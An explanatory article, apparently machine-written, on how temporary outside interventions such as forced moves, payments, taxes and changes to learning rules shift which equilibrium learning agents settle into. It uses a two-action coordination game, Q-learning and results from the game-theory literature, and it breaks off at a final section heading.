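# How outside interventions change which equilibrium learning agents settle into

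## Learning agents, multiple equilibria and outside interventions

A learning agent is a person, a firm or a computer program that changes its behaviour in response to the results it gets. Examples include a petrol station that adjusts its price after a bad week, a commuter who tries a different road and a program that bids for advertising space. When several learning agents interact, each agent's results depend on what the others do, and the others are learning too, a process called co-adaptation. It often leads to a Nash equilibrium (or simply an equilibrium), a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

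Many situations have more than one equilibrium. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either habit sustains itself. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can do much better in some equilibria than in others. Equilibrium selection is whatever determines which equilibrium the agents reach, and an outside intervention can be part of it. For example, a regulator caps a price, an exchange halts trading, an operator overrides a program, or a city charges drivers for entering the centre. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) count the release of a powerful AI system as such an intervention. They argue that it can tip a social system into a different equilibrium, with consequences that long outlast the disturbance. They argue from theory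 and examples, and leave open when a temporary intervention has a lasting effect.

### A game with two stable outcomes

A small game can show most of what can happen. Agents from a large population meet at random in pairs, and each plays A or B. A might be a new technical standard that works better than the old one, B, but is useless to anyone whose partner has not adopted it.

| Payoff to an agent | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
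| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 2 | 3 |

If everyone plays A, an agent that switches to B lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. If everyone plays B, an agent that switches to A lowers its payoff from 3 to 0. Both patterns are therefore equilibria.

If a share x of the population plays A, an agent meets an A-player with probability x. The average payoff is then 4x for playing A and 2x + 3(1 − x), or 3 − x, for playing B, so A is better when x exceeds 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both actions yield 2.4 and nobody gains by switching, so this mixture is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. With a few more A-players, A becomes the better action and more agents switch to it, which widens the gap until everyone plays A. With a few more B-players, the same process leads everyone to play B.

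The set of starting points from which learning leads to a given resting place is its basin of attraction. In this game the basin of all-A is every share above 0.6, and the basin of all-B is every share below it. The survey Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, gives the general reason why the two pure patterns attract learners and the mixture does not. For a broad class of learning methods, an equilibrium is stable and attracting exactly when it is strict, meaning that any agent that deviates alone loses something. (The class is that of no-regret learners, whose average payoff over time is at least that of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight.)

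Either of the two stable equilibria could be seen as the natural outcome. All-A is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. All-B is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that B has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action (2.5, compared with 2 for A). In two-player games of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction, as *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* describes.

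Games with this tension between the better outcome and the safer one are called Stag Hunts. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) gives the usual story, in which two people can hunt a stag together or forage alone, and anyone who hunts without a partner gets gored. In the models of *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), when the equilibrium with higher payoffs is also the safer one, large populations subject to small random errors end up there in the long run, whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

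In a symmetric game with two actions, the threshold of 0.6 depends little on how the agents learn. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compare agents who switch to the current best action with agents who copy others who are doing well. With two actions, both rules increase the share of agents playing the better-paid one, so the basins are identical and only the speed differs.

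With a third action, this agreement can disappear, and the two kinds of learner reach different equilibria from nearly every starting point. Golman and Page construct games in which this happens, with actions we can label X, Y and Z. Z always pays nothing. Y pays 2, unless even a small share of the population plays X, in which case it loses heavily. Agents who switch to the best current action first move to Z, which leaves few playing X, so Y becomes attractive and takes over. Agents who copy success abandon Y at once because its losses are so large. With Y gone, X pays better than Z and spreads. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* adds that in some coordination games even a small presence of a second learning rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches. The A/B game is therefore useful for understanding mechanisms but not for estimating where the threshold lies in a real market.

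### Moving agents for a while

Suppose that 100 agents all play B and that an outsider forces 59 of them to play A. During the intervention, A yields 2.36 and B yields 2.41, so the other 41 have no reason to switch. When the intervention stops, the 59 find that B yields more and return to it. An observer who looked only during the intervention would have reported that 59% of the population had adopted A, the better standard.

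With 61 agents playing A, A now has the higher payoff, 2.44 against 2.39 for B. The remaining 39 agents therefore do better by switching to A, and each switch raises A's payoff further. When the outsider leaves, everyone plays A and no agent would gain by switching back, whereas the intervention had no lasting effect with two fewer agents.

An outside intervention can also move agents out of the better equilibrium. If all 100 agents play A and an outsider pushes 41 of them to B, the share playing A falls to 0.59. The rest then switch to B as well, and the group settles into the equilibrium that pays 3. This takes 20 fewer displaced agents than the 61 needed to reach the better equilibrium. An interruption imposed for an unrelated reason, such as safety, could accidentally cause the shift to the worse equilibrium if it affected enough agents at once.

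### What a Q-learner knows

These sums assume agents who know what both actions currently pay. Real learners often don't. A seller, as Bichler and colleagues note, sees the profit from the price it charged and learns nothing about the prices it did not charge. Q-learning is a standard method for programs in that position. The program keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of what each action is worth in each situation it can recognise. After every round it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

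new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one result moves the estimate. When an action affects later rounds, the agent also counts an estimate of future payoffs as part of the result, giving less weight to more distant ones. In the A/B game every round is the same, so including future payoffs doesn't change how A compares with B.

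Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. Without exploration, it could go on forever believing something false about an action it never takes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a pattern is stable under this kind of learning if every agent's favoured action strictly beats the alternatives, given how much everyone explores. We can check this condition in the A/B game. If all agents favour A, the share actually playing it is 1 − ε/2, because half of the random picks land on B. That share stays above 0.6 as long as ε is below 0.8, so ordinary amounts of exploration don't directly threaten either equilibrium.

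Without random fluctuations, a population of Q-learners that enters a basin of attraction stays there. Fluctuations can push it out, and *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) emphasises that exploration is one source of them. The equilibrium an intervention reaches may therefore not be the one that survives such shocks in the long run.

For Q-learners, the starting point that matters is their stored value estimates. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a close relative of Q-learning, and in its two-equilibrium game the outcome depends on which side of the basin boundary the initial estimates lie. This changes the example of the 61 agents. Suppose all 100 agents have learned that B is worth about 3 and A about 0, and the outsider then forces 61 of them to play A and lets them learn from what they earn. Their estimate for A rises to roughly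 2.4, but their estimate for B stays at about 3 because they have stopped playing it. If the outsider stops forcing them at this point, they go straight back to B.

The change has to come from the other 39 agents. They play B nearly all the time, so their estimate for it soon falls to about 2.4. Their estimate for A improves only in the rare rounds when they try it. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every payoff equals its average, an agent needs more than 30 tries of A before its estimate for A exceeds its estimate for B. At an exploration rate of 2%, an agent tries A in one round out of a hundred, so this takes more than 3,000 rounds. Once the 39 have switched to A, its payoff is close to 4, the forced agents' estimate for A passes 3 within a few rounds, and the outsider can leave. An intervention therefore has to move enough agents and last until the agents' estimates have caught up.

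### Changing the payoffs

An outsider can also leave the agents free to choose and pay them 1 for every round in which they play A. A now yields 4x + 1, compared with 3 − x for B, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A population with half its members on A, which would otherwise have moved back to B, now moves toward A. The payment can stop once the share has passed 0.6, because A then yields more than B even without it. If the payment stops at 0.55, the population returns to B.

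A population in which everyone plays B doesn't respond to the payment, because a lone agent that switches gets only the payment of 1, against 3 for staying put. The payment has moved the boundary, but the population is too far from it for the move to matter. A boundary can also shift without a payment. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* proves that the basin of the better equilibrium grows as players put more weight on each other's payoffs. In the A/B game, agents who count a partner's payoff as fully as their own also tip at 0.4.

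With a payment above 3, even a lone A-player does better than the B-players around it, so all-B is no longer an equilibrium, and learners that explore will move to A from any starting point. Once they all play A, the payment can end, because A then earns 4 and B only 2. A brief payment of 3.1 can therefore move learners from all-B to all-A, which a permanent payment of 1 cannot do.

An intervention can therefore do three things:

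- It can move agents from one basin to another, as the outsider did with 61 of them.
- It can shift the boundary between the basins while it is in force, as the payment of 1 did.
- It can change the game so that an equilibrium disappears, as a payment above 3 does, or a ban on B.

Real measures can change both what agents currently do and which equilibria are possible. A temporary price cap, for example, forces sellers off their old prices and, while it lasts, makes the old high-price equilibrium impossible.

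### Does the effect remain after the intervention ends?

To test whether an intervention has selected an equilibrium, researchers can end it, give the agents time to learn again, and check whether the new pattern remains. If it does, the system shows hysteresis, which means that a new state persists after its cause is gone. The intervention with 61 agents passes this test, while the one with 59 fails. Whether the payment of 1 passes depends on the state of the population when the payment began and when it stopped.

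Many useful measures fail this test. If an agent playing B against an A-player gets 5 instead of 2, B becomes the better action whatever the others do, and all-B is the only equilibrium, although everyone would be better off at all-A. A payment of 4 for playing A brings the whole population to A and keeps it there while the payment lasts. When it ends, an agent facing an A-player gets 4 from playing A and 5 from playing B, so the agents drift back to B. The payment worked like ordinary regulation, such as a speed limit or a fuel tax, which changes behaviour for as long as it changes the incentives. It did not select between equilibria, because the game has only one without the payment.

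A measure that selects an equilibrium can be brief, and its benefits continue without supervision, but so does the damage if it selects the wrong equilibrium. A standing measure needs funding and enforcement indefinitely, but whoever imposed it can usually undo it.

In the altered game, Q-learners who have settled on A will keep playing it for some time after the payment stops, until exploration shows them that B now pays 5. Someone who ran the test a week after the payment stopped might therefore mistake slow learning for persistence. Checking whether any agent would gain by switching also helps tell the two apart. When everyone plays A, no agent would gain by switching in the original A/B game, whereas every agent would in the altered game, and they keep playing A only because they haven't yet learned that B pays more.

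### Resting places that are not equilibria

Ignorance can sustain a pattern of behaviour for much longer than a week. A rest point is a pattern at which learning stops changing behaviour, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In the simplest cases, agents only copy others. Golman and Page observe that under pure imitation, an action absent from the population at the start can never enter it. If everyone plays B and an outsider offers such imitators 4 for playing A, all-B is no longer an equilibrium, but everyone keeps playing B because there is no A-player to copy. Removing an equilibrium therefore changes the behaviour only of learners that try new actions.

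Q-learners explore, but sometimes not enough. Geng and colleagues analyse two identical learners in a game where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Defecting is always better by 1, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Yet if both agents begin with sufficiently optimistic estimates and explore in only 1% of rounds, they settle into cooperating most of the time. While cooperation has the higher estimate, both cooperate, and the inflated estimate falls toward cooperation's actual payoff until it drops below the estimate for defection. Both then defect and receive almost nothing. Because they now defect in nearly every round, the estimate for defection falls quickly, and cooperation soon has the higher estimate again. The agents stay near the point where the two estimates are equal. They almost never defect against a cooperating partner, so their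 estimates never reflect the high payoff from doing so.

In this example, the false resting place exists only while the exploration rate is below about 29%. At 50%, both agents learn to defect, so they happen to benefit from the mistake of settling at the false resting place. Simulated sellers can get stuck in a similar way at prices that none of them would choose if they had properly tried the alternatives. An outside intervention that leads them to try those alternatives can change their prices permanently without selecting between two equilibria.

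## Which equilibrium survives random shocks in theory

A population that has settled on A can still leave it if enough agents play B by mistake in the same round. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, worked out where such mistakes lead if they keep happening. In a simple version of their model, each agent plays the best reply to what the population did in the previous round, except that with a small probability ε it plays the other action.

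Because of the errors, no pattern lasts forever, but the population can spend far more time at one equilibrium than at another. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero.

### Counting errors

In the A/B game with 100 agents, it takes 61 simultaneous errors to leave all-B but only 41 to leave all-A, the same numbers that an outsider had to move. (At exactly 60% the two actions tie, and tied agents are assumed to go back to the pattern they came from.)

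Play leaves all-B only if 61 of the 100 agents err in the same round, whereas 41 errors are enough to leave all-A. The probability that 61 particular agents all err is ε⁶¹. For 41 agents it is ε⁴¹, which is larger by a factor of 1/ε²⁰. There are also about twice as many ways to pick 41 agents as 61, but this adds little. If agents err in one round out of ten, a stay at all-B lasts about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as long as a stay at all-A, and the ratio grows as errors become rarer. All-B is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium, even though everyone earns less there. Mailath and colleagues show that in symmetric games with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one because it has the larger basin of attraction.

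### How long a push to A lasts

Suppose an outsider has moved the population to all-A and left. Random errors will eventually bring back B, so the intervention makes no difference in the very long run. But with 100 agents and an error rate of 10%, 41 or more agents err in the same round only about once in 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds, or nearly 70 million years at one round per second.

In a small group of ten agents with the same error rate, however, five simultaneous errors are enough to leave all-A, which happens about once in 600 rounds. Leaving all-B takes seven simultaneous errors, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. An outsider who wants ten sellers to stay at A would therefore have to intervene regularly.

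These waiting times also assume that agents err independently. If a faulty software update can make half of them play B at once, the intervention's effect lasts only until the next such update.

The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be short even in a large population if agents interact only with their neighbours. If the 100 agents are arranged in a circle, each plays only with the two beside it. When everyone plays A and two adjacent agents err, each now has one neighbour playing A and one playing B. Half playing A is below the 60% threshold, so both stay with B. The agents on either side of the pair switch to B for the same reason. The block of B-players grows by two each round and covers the circle after 49 rounds. At an error rate of 1%, some adjacent pair errs about once in 100 rounds. At the same error rate, leaving A takes about 10⁵⁴ rounds when everyone can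 meet everyone.

Local interaction speeds up only the move to B. An agent in the circle prefers A only if both its neighbours play A, so the agents at the two ends of a block of A-players switch to B each round. If an outsider moved 98 of the 100 agents to A and the remaining two were neighbours, all 98 would switch to B within 49 rounds. The effect of a temporary intervention can therefore depend more on who interacts with whom than on how many agents it moves.

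### When the error rate depends on the situation

In the models so far, agents make errors at the same rate whatever state the population is in. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that this makes little sense if the errors are experiments. Agents at all-A already earn the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to try anything else, whereas agents at all-B might experiment in the hope of doing better.

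Their worked example is the A/B game with every payoff doubled, which doesn't change the threshold. Agents err with probability ε in B's basin and with the smaller probability εᵃ in A's, where a is greater than 1. The probability of leaving B is then about ε⁶⁰, and that of leaving A about ε⁴⁰ᵃ. If a exceeds 3/2, leaving A is less likely than leaving B, and the prediction switches from B to A. For example, if agents err in 1% of rounds at B, A survives if they err in fewer than about 0.1% of rounds at A.

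The general theorem applies to any game and any way that errors affect behaviour. For each strict equilibrium, some choice of small error rates makes the population spend almost all its time there. Without some account of why agents make errors, stochastic stability therefore can't rule out any strict equilibrium.

The original prediction is easy to overturn when the two basins are of similar size, but hard to overturn when they are very unequal. If A needed 90% of the population instead of 60%, the exponent a would have to exceed 9 to overturn it. If agents made errors in 1% of rounds at B, they would then have to make them in fewer than one in 10¹⁸ rounds at A.

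Bergin and Lipman also set out a defence of the original result. If errors at A are rarer than at B by a fixed factor, such as ten, the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected as error rates approach zero, because leaving B takes 20 more errors than leaving A, and this eventually outweighs any fixed factor. But real agents' error rates don't approach zero. If each of 100 agents errs in 10% of rounds at B, all-A lasts longer than all-B even when errors at A are only three and a half times rarer.

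It is also unclear which way error rates should vary. Agents may experiment less when they are doing well, which favours A, or they may avoid mistakes that lose them more payoff, which favours B. Log-linear learning, one of the rules that Zhang and colleagues discuss, favours B because the probability of an error falls exponentially with the payoff lost. The first agent to leave all-B loses 3, and the loss falls steadily to zero at the threshold, so 60 errors lose about 90 in total. The first agent to leave all-A loses 2, and 40 errors lose about 40. B's advantage therefore grows from 60 against 40 in number of errors to 90 against 40 in total payoff lost.

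Another rule in the same paper works in the first way. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action and very rarely experiments. If any agent's action changes, a content agent may become discontent. It then picks actions at random until it becomes content again, which is more likely when its payoff is high. If agents' payoffs are interdependent enough, the stochastically stable outcomes are those with the highest total payoff, which in the A/B game means all-A.

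Someone who controls when agents experiment can therefore select an equilibrium without paying anyone or forcing anyone's choice. The operator of a group of trading programs could cut their exploration whenever profits are high. The rule has to stay in place, because B regains its advantage if the operator removes it, though a large population may take a very long time to move to B.

A temporary intervention might have a lasting effect if agents experiment less as they gain experience. Bergin and Lipman report a result by the economist Lawrence Blume that if error rates fall quickly with the number of times the population has visited a state, the states it visits often early on can become very hard to leave. If an outsider held agents at A during that early period, they could end up hardly ever trying B again.

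Making everyone explore more for a while has the opposite effect. If an outsider raises the exploration rate above 80%, agents that started at all-A move into B's basin of attraction and settle on B once exploration returns to normal. Enough random play favours the risk-dominant action in any symmetric two-action game of this kind.

### Changing agents' attitude to risk

B appeals to agents mainly because it is safe, so a planner could also try to make them less worried about risk. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) calculate how many agents' attitudes to risk the planner would have to change, and by how much. In their example, an A-player gets 4 against A and 0 against B, while a B-player gets 3 against A and 2 against B. Agents who care only about average payoffs prefer A once more than two thirds of the population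 plays it, and all-B is stochastically stable.

The planner makes some agents risk-seeking, which means they give extra weight to the best possible result. The parameter β measures this extra weight, and an agent with β = 0 values a payoff at its average. An agent with β above 0 values an uncertain payoff Z at (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], where E is the average over possible results. At β = 2, an agent prefers A once 3 agents in 100 play it, even though A then pays 0.12 on average and B pays 2.03.

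Let p be the share of agents the planner changes, and let L and H be the shares of A-players above which unchanged and changed agents, respectively, prefer A. In a large population, all-A becomes the only stochastically stable equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- p > 2L − 1
- H < max(1 − L, p/2)

The first condition comes from counting errors. Once the changed agents play A, a further share of L − p must err before the others follow. For the population to leave all-A, a share of 1 − L must err. All-A is the more durable pattern if L − p is smaller than 1 − L, which means p > 2L − 1. This threshold is one third of the population in the example and would be one fifth in the A/B game. The second condition ensures that the changed agents move to A readily enough. Both conditions are needed, so changing too few agents fails however bold they become, and changing nearly everyone fails if they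 become only slightly bolder.

With 100 agents, the planner has to change 34. If their β rises from 0 to 2, three errors are enough to start the changed agents moving from B to A, and another 33 errors move the rest. Going back from all-A to the split population takes 34 errors. By the same formulas, a β of 0.6 would also satisfy both conditions, so such an extreme attitude isn't necessary.

In this example, the two error counts, 33 and 34, differ by one, and that difference decides the outcome only if errors are extremely rare. The 33 errors must all be made by the 66 unchanged agents, but any of the 100 agents can make the 34, so there are about 80 million times as many ways for the 34 errors to occur. At an error rate of 1%, a rough count suggests that the planner would need to change about 38 agents for all-A to outlast the split.

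Changing too few agents can be worse than doing nothing. When β = 2 and between about 4% and 33% of agents are changed, the population ends up split in the long run, with the changed agents playing A and the others B. Average payoffs then fall below the 2 that everyone earned at all-B. At a share of 30%, the changed agents earn 1.2 and the others 2.3, for an average of 1.97. A programme that expands gradually could pass through this range and look like a failure before it reached the share it needed.

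Adding risk-seeking newcomers takes more agents than changing existing ones, because all the cautious agents are still there. The planner would have to add 51 to the original 100. Mohammadi and colleagues don't estimate how long the population takes to reach its long-run state. It could take far too long to be useful, because dozens of errors have to happen at the same time. In practice, the planner would probably also need to push the population into A's basin.

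### Changing how agents learn

The learning rule affects which equilibrium agents reach before rare errors matter. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* studies this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The two agents remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For a range of settings, there are two equilibria, one in which both always defect and one in which both play grim trigger, which here means cooperating only if both cooperated in the previous round.

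The agents keep their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds, learn their best responses to each other, and then revise. If they adopt the new response immediately, exactly 1/4 of starting points lead to the cooperative equilibrium. If they move their stored value estimates only part of the way toward the new ones, that share can be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4. The equilibria are the same in both cases.

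The change comes from starting points where the agents disagree. Suppose one always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each agent's best response is to adopt the other's strategy, so they end up cooperating if the defector switches first and defecting if the other agent does. With immediate updates, each is equally likely to switch first. With very small updates, the agent whose new estimates favour switching more strongly tends to switch first. If the defector's estimates favour switching twice as strongly as the other agent's do, the agents end up cooperating from three quarters of these starting points, compared with one quarter if they favour it half as strongly.

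Slow updating can therefore favour either cooperation or defection. It favours cooperation when agents are very patient and rarely explore. The cooperative basin then approaches a size between 34% and 69% if the payoffs are 0.8 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. These results assume that each batch is long enough for agents to learn the value of every response exactly.

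An agent can also take into account that its partner is learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions to raise their own payoff. It adds a correction for how an agent's current behaviour will influence what its partner learns next. On a grid of 441 starting points in a Stag Hunt, the correction raises the share leading to the better equilibrium from 27.0% to 42.6%. It switches 72 starting points to the better equilibrium and none away from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of runs that end in cooperation rises from 8% to 37%.

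This correction can be temporary. If it stays on permanently, it may hold the agents slightly away from the original equilibrium, so the researchers also tried switching it off after a warm-up period. Agents that have entered the basin of the better equilibrium by then should stay there under ordinary learning, much as the 61 agents in the A/B game did. In 80 Stag Hunt runs per method, agents reached the better equilibrium in 42.5% of runs with the temporary correction, 41.25% with the permanent one and 31.25% with none. The gain remained after the correction was switched off, although 80 runs are too few to establish its size, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

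Evidence from larger learning systems is much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues also trained neural networks on a cooperative cooking game, with 25 runs per method. The median score was zero for every method, and most of the correction's apparent benefit came from a single successful run. When they switched the correction off at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned to cooperate, which suggests the warm-up hadn't brought the agents into the right basin.

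## What temporary payments and taxes can do in theory

An outsider can often change agents' payoffs but not how they learn. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator that watches agents repeat a game for N rounds and can pay them after each round but never fine them. The mediator succeeds if, as N grows, the agents play a chosen equilibrium in almost every round and the average payment per round shrinks to zero. The researchers call this the steering problem.

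The mediator knows the game but not how the agents learn, and assumes only that they are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the extra amount it would have earned by playing the best fixed action throughout, counting the mediator's payments as earnings. For many learning methods, total regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N. A regret of √N is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

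### Why a fixed budget fails

A mediator with a fixed budget, however large, will fail to steer some no-regret learners away from a bad equilibrium if the game goes on long enough. The learners in the proof play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium with the payments included. When the payments are large enough that it no longer is, they switch to actions that earn the payments, then return to the bad equilibrium as soon as they can.

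Suppose two such learners are playing B in the A/B game and the mediator has 300 to spend. To make a player prefer A while its partner plays B, the mediator has to offer more than 3. If it pays one player to switch, both play B again in the next round unless it makes another such offer. It can do this fewer than 100 times before its money runs out, and the players then stay at B for good.

These players still count as no-regret learners. B is the best reply to B, so they add to their regret only in the rounds when the mediator disrupts them. With fewer than 100 disruptions in a million rounds, their average regret per round is close to zero.

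### A promise that rarely has to be paid

The mediator can succeed if its total budget grows with N, but more slowly than N, so that the average payment vanishes. It compensates agents who play the target action when others don't, and adds a small bonus for playing the target action at all. In the A/B game, it could pay an A-player 3.1 if its partner plays B and 0.1 if its partner plays A:

| Payoff including payments | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
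| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays A | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Agent plays B | 2 | 3 |

A is now better by at least 0.1 whatever the partner does, which makes it a strictly dominant action. The compensation covers a player's loss when the partner plays B, so none is due once everyone plays A. Zhang and colleagues take this idea from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that compensation alone makes the target action at least as good as any other. The bonus is needed to break ties, because a no-regret learner may choose either of two equally good actions.

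A larger bonus makes agents comply sooner but costs more once they do. If the bonus is α, each round in which an agent plays B adds at least α to its regret, so an agent whose total regret over N rounds is at most √N can play B in at most √N/α of them. With 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, or 10%. The average payment to each agent is then at most 0.1 in bonuses and 0.3 in compensation.

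For a game of 100 million rounds, the mediator can lower the bonus to 0.01. Agents then play B in at most 1% of rounds, and the average payment per agent is at most 0.04 per round. The limit on total payments per agent rises from 4,000 to 4 million, but the limit on the average payment is ten times lower. In general, as the number of rounds N grows, both the average payment and the distance from the target fall at least as fast as N^(−1/4).

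However, the mediator never withdraws its offer. The offer's average cost approaches zero as the agents settle on A, but it still protects anyone who plays A if their partner switches to B. If the mediator ended the offer, all-B would again be an equilibrium, and a no-regret guarantee wouldn't prevent the agents from returning to it.

### When the mediator sees only what happened

The mediator can learn everything it needs by watching the agents play if each agent makes only one choice in the game. But in a game with several steps, it sees only the choices the agents made, not those they would have made in situations that never came up. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this limited view, no fixed cap on the payment per round is high enough for every game.

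Their counterexample is a version of the Stag Hunt. Suppose it has ten players. Each round is randomly either a solo hunt for one player or a joint hunt for everyone, and players can't tell which kind they are in. In a solo hunt, the player gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In a joint hunt, the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing, but if all ten choose stag, each gets 1. Always choosing stag and always choosing hare are both equilibria, and the stag equilibrium has twice the payoff.

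If everyone is choosing hare, the mediator could pay solo hunters to choose stag. But solo hunts are just as common at the stag equilibrium, so it would have to keep paying forever. Its only other option is to pay a player who chooses stag in a joint hunt just before the next player chooses hare. That sequence never happens at the stag equilibrium, so these payments would stop once the players got there.

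But while everyone else is choosing hare, a player can earn that payment only by going first in a joint hunt, which is a tenth as likely as being sent on a solo hunt. The payment therefore has to exceed 5, which is ten times what the player gives up by choosing stag in a solo hunt. With 100 players, it has to exceed 50.

The mediator can still succeed if the cap on payments grows in proportion to N^(1/8), where N is the length of the game. The mediator pays everyone a small bonus when all have followed the target, and a large sum to those who followed it when someone else did not. The guarantees are weaker than before, and the table shows them for learners whose regret grows like √N.

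| What the mediator faces | Bound on average payment and distance from target | Rounds needed to halve the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step game, or full strategies visible | N^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| The same, but it must also work out which equilibrium is best | N^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Game with several steps, only realised play visible | N^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

These are worst-case guarantees, and learning can be faster in practice. In most games the researchers simulated, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard game-playing algorithm exactly to the target.

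Payments alone are not always enough when the target equilibrium requires agents to randomise, so the mediator sometimes also has to recommend actions. Zhang and colleagues left open the case where the mediator has to find the best equilibrium in a game with several steps while seeing only the moves agents actually make. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) takes up this problem by splitting the rounds into learning rounds and steering rounds. In learning rounds, the mediator uses payments to test the agents and makes no recommendations. In steering rounds, it recommends actions.

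### A tax that treats both options alike

These payments all favour one action over another, which governments often find hard to sustain. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a temporary measure that treats both options alike. In its model, a population is stuck with a wasteful technology, W, although a more efficient one, S, is available. Each technology is worth more to its users the more widely it is used. If a share x of the population uses W, the payoff from W is x − γ and the payoff from S is 1 − x, where γ is the extra cost of W.

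The agents use a smooth form of Q-learning. They usually choose the option with the higher estimated value, but choose the other more often when the two values are close. A parameter T, called the temperature, sets how strongly they respond to the difference, from nearly always choosing the higher-valued option when T is very low to choosing almost at random when T is very high.

A 50% tax on all earnings halves the difference between the two payoffs, which has the same effect on the agents' choices as doubling the temperature. Returning the revenue to everyone in equal shares would not change this, because it would add the same amount to both payoffs.

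At low temperatures the population has two stable rest points, one with mostly W and one with mostly S, and an unstable one between them. As the tax rises, the mostly-W rest point and the unstable one move toward each other until they meet and vanish at a critical temperature. In the paper's example, 69% of the population uses W just before this happens and 15% just after.

When the tax ends, the population doesn't return to W, which is an example of hysteresis. Without a tax, W spreads only if its share is above (1 + γ)/2, which is always more than half. W's share is only 15%, so the whole population ends up using S. Only 31% of the population needs to have switched to S for this to happen.

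The model's formulas give the required tax rate. Shares of 69% and 15% correspond to a γ of about 0.04 and a critical temperature of about 0.43. If the agents' temperature without a tax is 0.1, the tax must take about 77% of their earnings to raise it to 0.43. If γ is 0.2, the critical temperature falls to 0.29 and a tax of about 66% is enough. The theorem starts from a temperature of zero, which a proportional tax can't raise, because agents at that temperature always choose the better option and the tax doesn't change which option is better.

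Leonardos and colleagues also prove that the mechanism works when a disturbance to the learning process varies with the state of the population, as long as the disturbance is always smaller than both γ and 1 − γ. This limit is strict in the example, where γ is about 0.04 and the payoff from full use of S is 1. Another theorem covers network effects of any strength and shows that a temperature of 1/2 is always enough.

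The researchers propose applying this to cryptocurrency mining. Miners stay with a method that uses a lot of electricity because a currency is safer when more people mine it. The researchers suggest a temporary tax on exchanges between cryptocurrencies and ordinary money, whatever mining method a currency uses.

### The same tax in the A/B game

In Leonardos and colleagues' model, S is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the A/B game, all-A is the better equilibrium but all-B is risk-dominant, and the same tax does harm.

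If x is now the share playing A, then A pays 5x − 3 more than B, and the rest points satisfy

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(5x − 3)/T))

The rest point near all-A disappears at a temperature of about 0.73. The share of the population playing A is 82% just before this point and less than 2% just after it. When the tax ends, that share is far below the 60% threshold, so everyone settles on B.

Here, 18% of the population playing B is enough to start the collapse, compared with 40% for the similar collapse in the previous section, where agents explore by picking actions at random. As more agents play B, A's advantage shrinks, so agents choose B more often, which shrinks the advantage further.

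If the agents' own temperature is 0.2, a 70% tax raises it to 0.67. About 91% of them still play A, and the rest return to A when the tax ends. A 75% tax raises the temperature to 0.8, which leaves about 3% playing A, and the others don't return when the tax ends. An official who had seen a 70% tax do no lasting damage would have little reason to expect this from a 75% tax.

No tax of this kind can move the population from all-B to all-A. Even an extreme tax only makes agents choose at random, which favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it is the better one. A single planned use of the tax can bring about the equilibrium that rare random errors would select in the very long run.

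A planner who wants all-A could combine the payment of 1 for playing A with the 75% tax. The payment is too small to work alone, but it makes A the risk-dominant action. If the tax is then added, and applies to the payment too, all-B is no longer stable and about 97% of the population ends up playing A. The planner can then end both measures, but must end the tax before the payment or at the same time. If the payment ends while the tax is still in force, the population falls back to 3% playing A and stays at B afterwards.

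### Why a temporary tax can work when a fixed budget fails

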